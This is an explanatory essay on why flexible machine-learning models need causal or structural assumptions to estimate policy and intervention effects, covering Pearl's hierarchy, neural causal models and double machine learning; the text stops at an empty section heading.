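# Why Flexible Machine-Learning Models Need Structural Assumptions to Answer Policy and Intervention Questions

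## How does a policy question differ from a prediction question?

A prediction question is about the value of some quantity, given what an observer already knows and assuming the world keeps running as it has. A policy question is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as a price, a tax, or the rule for granting bail. Machine learning has made prediction questions far easier to answer, mostly through flexible models such as neural networks and random forests (averages over many decision trees). These models can approximate almost any relationship, and their builders fit them mainly for predictive accuracy. Many econometricians hold that such a model, however well it predicts, cannot answer a policy question without assumptions from outside the data.

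Susan Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019) illustrates the difference with a hotel chain that wants to know how full its competitors are. Competitors publish their prices but not their occupancy, so the chain trains a model to predict occupancy from prices, local events and the weather. The model's estimates may be very accurate, and they will be higher when prices are high, because hotels raise their prices as they fill up. The chain then asks what would happen if it reprogrammed its own pricing software to charge 5 percent more in all circumstances. The correlation between price and occupancy does not imply that raising prices would fill more rooms.

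The model was trained correctly. The analyst starts with cases in which both the features (prices, weather) and the outcome (occupancy) are known, and adjusts the model until its predictive loss, often the average squared error, is small. A model that is too complex for its data can fit the quirks of those cases and then fail on others, so the analyst also scores it on cases kept out of training, which is called the held-out test. As Athey points out, this method requires only that the cases be independent and that the joint distribution of features and outcomes be the same in the training and test data. Raising prices by 5 percent in every circumstance breaks the second condition because it changes how prices relate to everything else.

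### Seeing a price and setting a price

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that half of all nights are busy and half are quiet, and that the software charges the high price on 80 percent of busy nights and 20 percent of quiet ones. On either kind of night, the high price lowers the hotel's occupancy by ten percentage points.

| Occupancy | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
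| Busy nights | 95% | 85% |
| Quiet nights | 60% | 50% |
| All nights, as the records show them | 67% | 78% |
| All nights, if the hotel fixed one price | 77.5% | 67.5% |

In the records, occupancy is 11 points higher on high-price nights than on low-price nights, because four in five high-price nights are busy. If the hotel charged the high price every night, half the nights would be busy, and occupancy would be 10 points lower than if it always charged the low price.

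These two rows use different notation. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases in which X happened to equal x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Setting a variable this way is an intervention, and the do-symbol comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, also uses a price as its example: sales data alone cannot show what doubling the price would do, because customers may choose differently under the new prices.

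What separates the two quantities in the hotel is confounding, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes their association differ from the causal effect. Here the common cause is demand. Write L for the type of night. Then, summing over the types l,

E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(l | x) · E[Y | x, l]

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(l) · E[Y | x, l]

The prediction and intervention formulas differ only in their weights. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give both formulas and the conditions under which the intervention formula is correct. L must capture every common cause that matters, and every treatment must have some chance of occurring at every value of L. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call the second condition overlap. If the software had charged the high price on every busy night, the cell that shows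 95 percent would be empty, and no reweighting could fill it. The combinations of values that occur are the data's support, and prediction beyond them is extrapolation.

A structural causal model states where such formulas come from. It consists of one equation for each variable, giving its causes and an unobserved factor, together with a distribution for the unobserved factors. For the hotel:

L = f(U₁), X = g(L, U₂), Y = h(L, X, U₃)

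To represent do(X = x), the analyst replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This also assumes that the intervention does not alter the relationships those equations describe. Wang and colleagues warn that giving a treatment can change how a patient behaves, in which case h no longer holds as written.

Statisticians often prefer the language of potential outcomes. Each night has two potential outcomes, Y(high) and Y(low), which are the occupancy it would have at the high price and at the low price. The average effect of the high price is the mean of Y(high) − Y(low). The records never contain both outcomes for the same night, and the missing one is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same unit had something been different. Wang and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from interventions using a coin bet that pays $10,000 for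 a correct guess. Before the toss, the intervention of guessing tails instead of heads makes no difference on average, but the counterfactual for someone who guessed heads and lost is that they would have won $10,000 with tails. Economists use "counterfactual" more loosely, for the forecast outcome of any alternative policy.

Identification means that unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would allow only one answer to the question. If the hotel never recorded which nights were busy, unlimited records would determine the 78 and the 67 exactly but not the 67.5. Estimation means getting an answer from a finite, noisy sample, and Heckman (2008) insists in *Econometric Causality* on keeping it separate from identification. Athey expects machine learning to change economics dramatically. She thinks it helps a great deal with estimation, especially when there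 are many variables and nobody knows the form of the relationship, but adds little to identification.

### Three policy problems

Policy questions differ in how far they reach beyond the records. Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, begin from three tasks:

- **Evaluating a policy already tried**, in the place where it was tried. Did last spring's price rise empty the hotel's rooms?
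- **Carrying the result to a new setting**, with other people or in another period. Would the same rise do the same at a sister hotel beside an airport?
- **Forecasting a policy never tried.** What if the hotel began to auction its rooms?

Success at evaluation is called internal validity, and success at applying the result elsewhere is called external validity. Forecasting the effects of untried policies is the most ambitious of the tasks, and Heckman remarks that economic policy analysts have to do it daily. The later *Causality and Econometrics* (Heckman and Pinto, 2022) adds another task, understanding the mechanism behind an effect, partly because knowing the mechanism helps forecast effects both in new settings and for untried policies.

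Held-out accuracy tests none of these directly. In the table's example, a model that sees only the price and predicts 78 and 67 gets the best possible score for such a model on new nights from the same hotel. A model that gave the correct causal answers, 67.5 and 77.5, would miss by 10.5 points at each price and score worse. Athey notes that econometricians often accept this loss of accuracy on purpose. They may use only the part of the price variation that comes from, say, the firm's input costs, which are unrelated to demand (the method of instrumental variables), and discard the rest, even though it helps predict sales.

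An accurate predictive model can also give the right causal effect. A model that uses the type of night as well as the price can reproduce all four cells at the top of the table, predict better than either of the other models, and give the right effect once the analyst averages the cells with the right weights. But the test score doesn't show whether the analyst has recorded every common cause. If one is missing, the estimated effect is off by the same amount in the training data and the held-out data.

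The difficulty is plainer for a new setting, because the held-out cases come from the old one. For an untried policy, there are no cases with the policy in force. A test does help answer a policy question when the held-out cases come from the changed conditions, as in data from an experiment, another region, or the months after a reform. Such data are much scarcer than the random samples of old records used to test most models.

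### What the outside assumptions supply

A structural assumption is a restriction that does not come from the data being fitted. It can concern what causes what, the shape of a function, or what stays fixed when policy changes, and each kind addresses a different failure.

Analysts deal with confounding by making assumptions about causal structure. For example, they might assume that demand is the only common cause of price and occupancy, or that input costs affect the price and have no other link to occupancy. Setting prices at random makes an assumption of this sort true by design. Without randomization, as Athey stresses, even unlimited data generally cannot refute the assumption, so the analyst has to defend it using knowledge of the hotel business.

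When the data do not cover the policy in question, an assumption about the shape of the relationship can make an estimate possible. If every recorded price lies between $100 and $150, assuming that occupancy falls linearly with price gives a forecast for $200. Assuming only that occupancy falls as price rises gives just an upper bound. The forecast therefore depends on the relationship staying linear up to $200, and there are no data above $150 to check this.

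The remaining failure occurs because people respond to rules. Suppose the hotel has never cut prices at the last minute and now starts to. Guests learn to book late, and the old relationship between price and bookings no longer holds, because it depended on what guests expected under the old rule. A relationship that mixes behaviour with the policy in force when the data were collected is called a reduced form, and a period or setting in which one rule holds is a policy regime. The remedy is to build the forecast from structural parameters. These are quantities with a meaning of their own, such as how much a guest will pay for a night's stay, and the analyst assumes they are the same under the old rule and the new. This property is called policy invariance. Heckman and Pinto give the simplest case, Y = α + βX, where invariance means that α and β do not change when someone changes X. Robert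 Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting centred on the absence of policy invariance.

Heckman and Vytlacil give the example of a country that has never charged university tuition and whose government wants to know how many students a fee would deter. Its records contain no fees, but other costs of study vary from student to student. If students treat a dollar of tuition exactly as they treat a dollar of other costs, their response to those costs gives their response to the fee. The forecast is valid only if this equivalence holds and the other costs are free of confounding. Records from a country without fees cannot confirm the equivalence.

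Narrower questions need fewer assumptions. Researchers who only evaluate existing programmes, using a treated group and a comparison group, can often avoid assumptions about shape or invariance, and some see this as a reason to trust their results more. Heckman and Vytlacil agree that this is an advantage and attribute it to the narrowness of the question. When the same researchers try to forecast, they need assumptions very similar to those they avoided.

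### When prediction is enough

Some policy decisions need only a good prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues drew attention to these "prediction policy problems" in 2015, and Athey takes up their example of hip replacement. Surgeons should not operate on a patient who will die within the year, so a model that predicts death from medical records can directly improve the decision. This works because the operation is assumed not to affect who dies that year, and because everyone already knows it is wasted on those who do. The strong claim that flexible models always need structural assumptions to answer policy questions therefore fails, or nearly fails, here. The decision still relies on a causal assumption, but one that is easy to defend without statistics. More generally, Liu and colleagues say that prediction alone suffices when the institution knows enough to specify the costs and benefits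 of each possible decision.

A risk score can be enough to guide one decision but not another. American courts use predictions of who will miss a court date or reoffend when they decide whom to detain before trial. Detention severely restricts liberty, but it prevents both outcomes almost by definition, so a prediction of risk provides much of the information a court needs. Courts also use the same scores to choose defendants for supervised release, which may involve counselling or an electronic tag. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether supervision works as mixed, and a high score doesn't show which defendants it would help.

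In potential-outcome terms, the usual rule treats people whose baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], exceeds a threshold, while the rule that does the most good treats those with the largest expected gain, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. The two rules can select quite different people. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports a case that Athey cites, in which a firm wanted to keep customers from leaving. Only half of the customers at high risk of leaving were also among those on whom an intervention worked best. Predicted risk is likewise not enough for decisions about hip replacement once the question shifts from whom to exclude to who would benefit most.

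A treatment rule based on a prediction model can harm patients while the model continues to predict well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and now wants to treat fewer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves the therapy for patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model better at separating survivors from non-survivors, and someone monitoring only its accuracy would conclude that it was working well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove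 a result about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They consider a simple setting in which either everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. If the model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has not changed the distribution of outcomes, and so was no use for deciding whom to treat.

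## Can a flexible model learn the effect of an intervention by observation alone?

Because the hotel's records showed which nights were busy, an analyst could separate the effect of price from the effect of demand. Now suppose the records contain only two variables, X and Y, but are unlimited in number, and the network fitted to them can be of any size. Two invented worlds show why even this may not be enough to learn the effect of an intervention.

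In World A, X is a fair coin. Y equals X with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. In World B, a hidden fair coin U influences both X and Y, but X has no influence on Y. X always equals U, and Y equals U with probability 0.9.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(X=1, Y=0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
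| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The first four rows contain everything that can be learned about X and Y from passive records, and they are the same in both worlds. The last row comes from replacing the equation for X. In World A, Y still follows X, so setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9. In World B, Y still follows the hidden coin, which is 1 half the time, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Switching X from 0 to 1 therefore raises the chance that Y = 1 by 80 percentage points in World A but does not change it in World B.

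Since the records have the same distribution in both worlds, a training procedure produces the same models with the same probabilities in both. But the correct value of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 in World A and 0.5 in World B, so a network that is right in one world is off by 0.4 in the other. An estimate of 0.7 limits the worst error to 0.2 but is wrong in both. More records only make the estimates of the same four frequencies more precise, and a larger network has nothing further to fit. Held-out records don't distinguish the worlds either, and neither does knowing that X comes before Y, since that may be true in both.

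A small experiment would distinguish World A from World B. If someone sets X to 1 in thirty cases, Y will equal 1 in about 27 of them in World A and about 15 in World B.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the coin example is typical. They sort questions into the three layers of Pearl's "ladder of causation". Layer 1 holds associations such as P(y | x), layer 2 holds interventions such as P(y | do(x)), and layer 3 holds counterfactuals. A fully specified structural causal model determines the answer to every question in all three layers. The theorem concerns someone who doesn't have the model and knows only the answers in a lower layer.

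Suppose one structural causal model is true. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to that model, if every model that agrees with it on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the whole higher layer. If layer 2 (interventions) collapsed to layer 1 (observations) in World A, no World B could match World A's observations but differ in the effects of interventions. Correlations would then be enough to answer every question about interventions.

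According to the theorem, the layers almost never collapse, meaning that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero. Bareinboim and colleagues group together models that agree on all counterfactuals and represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The exceptions take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area in a square, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a model in which X is a fair coin and Y copies it without error, because the answers in layers 1 and 2 then determine every counterfactual.

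The result is stronger for passive data, because layer 2 *never* collapses to layer 1. For every structural causal model, another model generates exactly the same records but implies different effects of interventions. How the proof constructs this second model depends on whether the variables in the true model are related.

Where they are, the rival has a single hidden factor that determines all the variables, so it reproduces the records even though no variable affects any other. World B is this kind of rival to World A. Bareinboim and colleagues also give a medical example in which 74 percent of treated patients and 32 percent of untreated patients survive. In the true model the drug is harmful on average, since 25 percent would survive if everyone took it and 40 percent would if nobody did. The treated patients do better because doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only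 in people with a natural resistance to the disease. A rival model with the same records makes survival depend only on hidden factors, so the drug has no effect.

When the variables are unrelated, the rival model contains an effect that never appears without an intervention. Let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins, and suppose that patients take a treatment exactly when the two coins match. Patients with U₁ = 1 always recover. Patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 would recover if treated, but their coins don't match, so they never take the treatment. Patients with U₁ = U₂ = 0 never recover. Treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent. Without further assumptions, a zero correlation is no evidence of a zero effect.

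Similarly, experimental results may not determine counterfactuals. Suppose half the patients in a trial recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. Every possible experiment on treatment and recovery would give the same results either way, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without treatment in the second. The proof that this problem is typical works by shifting a little probability between settings of the hidden factors, which changes a counterfactual but leaves all experimental results the same.

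Some statisticians distrust measure-zero arguments because they depend on the choice of measure. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) instead uses a topology, a mathematical description of which models lie close together. The open sets in this topology are exactly the hypotheses that statistical tests can verify given enough data. The models in which experiments settle all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, too thin to contain any open set. No test can therefore confirm an assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference, even with data from every conceivable experiment. The paper also shows that, without assumptions, observational data (layer 1) never determine the effects of all interventions (layer 2).

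### Neural networks as causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a large enough neural network, trained on the output of a causal system, would recover the system itself. This might seem possible because a network can approximate any function, so the paper separates what a network can represent from what it can learn.

A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which each equation is a feedforward network. The network for a variable takes as inputs the variable's causes and random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represent the unobserved factors. Two variables that share a random number have a hidden common cause. An analyst intervenes on X by replacing the network for X with a constant.

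Xia and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model with finitely many values per variable and no causal loops, some neural causal model matches it in all three layers. They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still holds, so for almost any true system, there are neural causal models that match the passive data perfectly but predict different effects of interventions. For example, one neural causal model reproduces World A and another reproduces World B. Both assign the same likelihood to every possible set of records, so the training loss is the same for both and can't be used to choose between them.

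Pearl had made a similar claim about deep learning in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie. Xia and colleagues quote the book's statement that deep-learning systems will never be able to answer questions about interventions as long as they use only data from the first rung of the ladder and have no causal model. The corollary supports this claim only when both conditions hold.

Xia and colleagues take away the second by giving the network a causal diagram. In such a diagram, an arrow from X to Y means that X is an input to the equation for Y, and a double-headed arrow means that the two variables may share unobserved factors. The diagram decides how the analyst wires the networks together: each network receives only the inputs that the arrows allow, and two networks share random numbers only where there is a double-headed arrow. The missing arrows carry the information, because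 each one rules out a class of models. For the coins, there are three diagrams to consider once Y cannot affect X:

| Diagram | What may link X and Y | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)), given the records |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | An effect of X on Y | 0.9 |
| X ↔ Y | A hidden common cause | 0.5 |
| X → Y and X ↔ Y | Either or both | Not determined |

The diagram doesn't restrict the shape of any relationship. For every structural causal model with a given diagram, some neural causal model with the same diagram gives the same results under every intervention. The networks remain flexible about how strongly X affects Y, at which values, and in combination with which other variables. The claim that flexible models need structural assumptions holds here in its narrowest form, since the assumption needed concerns only what causes what.

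### Pushing the effect down and up

Whether a diagram is informative enough depends on the question. Researchers have usually checked this with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x) as ordinary probabilities. Xia and colleagues prove that searching among neural causal models can in principle do the same job. Their algorithm trains two models with the same diagram to fit the data, one while minimising the effect and the other while maximising it. If both models give the same value, the data and the diagram allow only that value, and the algorithm returns it. If the values differ, the effect is not identified. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this procedure always determines correctly whether the effect is identified.

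For the copy that seeks the largest value of P(y | do(x)), the quantity to minimise over n records v₁, …, vₙ is

−(1/n) Σ log P̂(vₖ) − λ · log P̂(y | do(x))

The first part measures how badly the model fits the records. The second rewards a large effect, and the copy that seeks the smallest value uses 1 − P̂(y | do(x)) instead. In the simulations λ starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.001, so by the end the fit matters far more than the second part. In practice the two copies never agree exactly, so the analyst has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement.

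Xia and colleagues tried this on data from eight small simulated systems. The diagram identifies the average effect of X on Y in four of them but not in the other four. The identified cases include the "front-door" diagram, in which X and Y have a hidden common cause but X affects Y only through a recorded intermediate variable. Over 3,000 passes through the data, the gap between the two copies shrank slowly towards zero in the identified cases, while in the others it grew quickly and stayed large. The algorithm classified two of the unidentified diagrams correctly throughout training: the "bow" (the last row of the coin table) and the instrumental-variable diagram.

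Economists often use instrumental variables to estimate an effect as a single number by assuming something about its form, for instance that it is linear and the same for everyone. The neural causal model in the instrumental-variable result makes no such assumption, so the instrument leaves a range of possible effects.

In the identified cases, Xia and colleagues also compared the estimated effect with the true effect. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary generative model on the same data, without a diagram, and treated its P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)). With more data, this model reproduced the records more accurately, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong except in the one system where the two probabilities are equal. The neural causal model's estimates were about as accurate as those of a leading specialised method.

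These simulations test the optimisation but not the diagram, which Xia and colleagues knew to be correct because they had built the systems themselves. The algorithm would not detect a wrong diagram. Given records from World B and the diagram X → Y, the two copies would agree on 0.9, and the algorithm would report an identified effect where there is none. Two later versions also depend on the diagram they are given. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the method to counterfactuals and to any mixture of passive and experimental data. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) extends it to systems with many interacting objects, such as traffic scenes.

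### How far the impossibility reaches

The hierarchy theorem is consistent with learning about causes from passive data. Bareinboim and colleagues make this point in a footnote, noting that many of the best-known results in their field show how to do it with modest assumptions. The theorem compares the true model with *all* structural causal models over the same variables. Someone with grounds to exclude some of these models may be able to exclude every one that gives a different answer.

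A causal conclusion can be justified without drawing a causal diagram beforehand. Ibeling and Icard recall that if there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear, and the noise does not follow a bell curve, observational data determine the entire model, including which way the causal arrows point. Assumptions about the shape of the relationships and the noise replace the diagram here, but they still come from outside the data, so observation alone is still not enough.

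The theorem also doesn't measure how much remains unknown. Two models whose effects differ by a thousandth of a percentage point prevent collapse just as Worlds A and B do. For a policy decision, the size of the difference may be all that matters, and even the coin records restrict P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) to between 0.45 and 0.95. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, train neural networks to find the ends of such a range instead of choosing one model that fits.

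In bad cases, observational data lack much of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures this missing information in bits, using a system with one root variable set by a coin flip and two layers of m variables each. Without intervention, every variable equals the root, so the records contain only rows of zeros and rows of ones. Each variable in the upper layer may or may not have a link to each variable in the lower layer, which makes m² possible links. A link shows only when someone sets the upper variable to zero and the lower one is then always zero too. If all patterns of links are equally likely, no method that uses only observational data can recover the correct answers about interventions with a probability above 2 to the power −m², however many records it has. With ten variables in each layer, that is less than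 one chance in 10³⁰. However, m well-chosen experiments with exact results reveal every link.

Emadi's system has no hidden common cause, but the effect of an intervention is hard to learn from observation because the variables never vary separately. If every combination of values has some chance of occurring and the unobserved factors are independent, knowing the causal diagram reduces the missing information to a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the system. Emadi shows that when there are hidden common causes, the missing information can grow in proportion to the number of variables even if the diagram is known.

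Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrate the same difficulty in trained networks. Each of their images shows three handwritten digits. If the first digit is below 5, the correct label depends on whether the left digit is 5 or more. Otherwise, it depends on whether the right digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. Image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct rule in 26 percent of cases, because the networks had learned to rely on colour. Giving one digit in ten a random colour reduced this error rate to 3 percent as the training set grew.

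That last figure limits the pessimistic conclusion. The networks improved using only passive images in which colour and size did not always go together, without an experiment or a diagram. The labels depended on nothing outside the image, so there was no confounding to remove. In World B, varied records would not produce the same improvement, however many there were, because they all lack the variable that matters.

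Khanzadeh and colleagues then ask how many interventions it takes to find out what a network responds to. Their method keeps every candidate explanation that fits the records. It repeatedly chooses an edit on which the candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the outcome wrongly, stopping when the remaining candidates agree on all edits up to a certain size. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The resulting guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the candidates at the start. The researchers deliberately left it out for three networks, and in one set of tests that included changes to the networks' internal values, 97 percent of runs ended with an invalid guarantee. Twenty extra edits chosen at random exposed 69 percent of these. Experiments therefore greatly reduce the dependence on prior assumptions but do not eliminate it.

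The theorem does not require the outside knowledge to come from a human analyst. It could come from experiments, training on simulated causal systems, or text. Pearl revised the claim made in *The Book of Why* because of systems trained on text. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), Pearl described asking ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl said the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold for such systems because their data are text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He did not extend this to a network trained on records of actual firing squads, which is in the same position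 as the model that sees only X and Y.

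## Once a causal assumption is made, what can machine learning do?

Once an analyst has made a causal assumption or run an experiment, most of the remaining work is prediction, which flexible models do well. The assumption identifies the effect, and a model then estimates it from the analyst's records. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that machine learning becomes useful only after the researcher has defined the effect of interest and understood the assumptions that connect it to the data.

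In this literature, D usually stands for the treatment, Y for the outcome and X for the recorded background variables. In the hotel example, D is 1 on high-price nights and 0 on low-price nights, Y is occupancy, and X is the type of night, busy or quiet.

### Three ways to identify an effect

Randomisation makes the treatment independent (written ⊥) of both potential outcomes:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D, so E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

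If the hotel sets each night's price by coin toss, busy nights will be about equally common at both prices, and the difference in average occupancy estimates the effect of price. Even an experiment relies on the assumption that each case's outcome depends only on its own treatment, as Wang and colleagues point out. A high price on Friday that sends guests to Saturday would violate this assumption.

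Without an experiment, the analyst can assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, so that the treatment is as good as random among cases with the same X. Adding overlap gives

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X and 0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[ E[Y | D = 1, X] − E[Y | D = 0, X] ]

This is the reweighting formula for the hotel in different notation. The analyst can calculate the inner averages by hand when there are only two types of night. But with hundreds of background variables, hardly any two cases have the same X, so the analyst needs a model to estimate the averages.

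An instrument Z is a variable that shifts the treatment but has no other link to the outcome. In the simplest version,

Y = θD + ε, E[ε | Z] = 0 and Cov(Z, D) ≠ 0, so θ = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

Suppose the hotel charges the high price on 40 percent of nights when energy is cheap and 70 percent when it is expensive, and occupancy is 3 points lower when energy is expensive. If energy costs affect occupancy only through the room price, the high price lowers occupancy by 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. When effects vary between cases, this ratio gives the average effect only for cases whose treatment the instrument changes, and only if it changes treatment in the same direction in all of them.

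The flexible model's task here is to predict the treatment D from the instrument Z. Economists who use rainfall as an instrument, for example, must choose between its level, its logarithm and its deviation from the historical average. As Ahrens and colleagues explain, economists can use a model to make that choice from the data. The model cannot establish that rainfall affects the outcome only through the treatment.

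### Double machine learning

Suppose that the treatment shifts the outcome by the same amount θ in every case, while the background variables may act in any way at all:

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

The hotel fits this model exactly, with θ = −10, g(busy) = 95 and g(quiet) = 60. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) shows why the plug-in method gives biased estimates of θ. This method trains a flexible model of g, subtracts its predictions from Y, and regresses the remainder on D. Flexible models need regularisation, which limits their complexity to keep them from fitting noise but also biases their predictions, often towards the average.

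Suppose the regularised model estimates g as 91 on busy nights and 64 on quiet ones, each 4 points too close to the middle. Subtracting these values leaves 85 − 91 = −6 on a busy high-price night and 50 − 64 = −14 on a quiet one. Since four in five high-price nights are busy, the plug-in estimate of θ is the weighted average, −7.6. This estimate attributes to price some of the influence of demand that the model missed, because high prices and high demand go together. More data improves the model of g, but its error usually shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error, so the bias eventually becomes the larger part of the error in the estimate.

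Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts the treatment. The version that works with residuals has four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into, say, five groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X, using only the other four folds.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values in the fold left out. This gives an outcome residual Ỹ and a treatment residual D̃ for every case.
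4. Pool the folds and regress one residual on the other: θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃².

In the hotel example, the correct prediction of occupancy from the type of night alone is 87 percent for busy nights and 58 percent for quiet ones. The correct probability of a high price is 0.8 on busy nights and 0.2 on quiet ones. A busy night with a high price therefore has an occupancy residual of 85 − 87 = −2 and a price residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while a busy night with a low price has residuals of 8 and −0.8. On quiet nights, the residuals are −8 and 0.8 at the high price, and 2 and −0.2 at the low price. The occupancy residual is −10 times the price residual in all four cases, so the regression coefficient is −10.

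The table shows what happens when regularisation pulls all the predictions towards the average.

| Error in predicted occupancy | Error in predicted probability of a high price | Plug-in estimate of θ | Residual estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.04 | −7.6 | −8.9 |
| 2 points | 0.02 | −8.8 | −9.7 |
| 1 point | 0.01 | −9.4 | −9.9 |
| None | None | −10 | −10 |

The residual method still has some bias, but this bias shrinks much faster than the plug-in estimate's as predictions improve. Halving the prediction errors halves the bias of the plug-in estimate but cuts the bias of the residual estimate to about a quarter, because the latter depends only on products and squares of those errors. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. If both prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, their product shrinks faster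 than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error. The analyst can then compute a confidence interval for θ as if the predictions were exact.

The folds also keep overfitting from biasing the estimate. A model trained on a night's occupancy will have fitted some of that night's noise, so its error there is correlated with the noise left in the regression. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a case with 1,000 observations, a true effect of zero, and 200 instruments, only six of which affected the treatment. When the same data were used for both steps, boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) gave an average estimate of 0.37, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With separate folds, the average was −0.02, and 96 percent of the intervals contained zero.

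The assumption that θ is the same for everyone is not essential. For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, the analyst can predict each case's outcome with and without treatment, writing ℓ(1, X) and ℓ(0, X) for the predictions and r(X) for the probability of treatment, and average

ℓ(1, X) − ℓ(0, X) + [D / r(X) − (1 − D) / (1 − r(X))] · (Y − ℓ(D, X))

The last term corrects the predicted difference using the prediction errors for the outcomes that did occur. Ahrens and colleagues tested this formula on simulated data based on 9,915 American households, in which eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan raised financial assets by about $6,889. The formula had a bias of $47, compared with $595 when using only the outcome predictions and $756 when using only the treatment probabilities. All three methods used separate folds.

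### How much the choice of model matters

Double machine learning needs weaker assumptions about shape than older methods did, but it still needs some. If g can be any function of many variables, no known method learns it fast enough. Published guarantees assume, for example, that only a few of the variables matter or that g is smooth, and many of these guarantees do not cover the software's default settings.

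Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much faster workers take a job when it pays more, using data on 258,352 jobs posted on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The background variables included the text of the advertisement. They tried twelve models for the two predictions, and the resulting estimates of θ ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85 percent of the variation in how long jobs took to fill, and their estimates were all between −0.06 and −0.04. The neural networks explained less than 4 percent, and their estimates were unstable.

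Held-out accuracy is therefore useful again, as a check on the two auxiliary predictions, though it still cannot reveal a missing confounder.

Flexible models can also help when the data set is small. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues had only 656 households, but their eight background variables had 3,072 possible combinations. They identified the effect by assuming "parallel trends", meaning that without an admission, the spending of admitted households would have changed as it did among similar households not yet admitted. Double machine learning and a conventional method both found a large rise in spending immediately after admission. But for one group, one survey wave later, the flexible estimate was $937 and the conventional one $2,534. Both methods used the same causal assumption, so the choice of functional form can matter even after the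 effect is identified.

### Effects that differ from case to case

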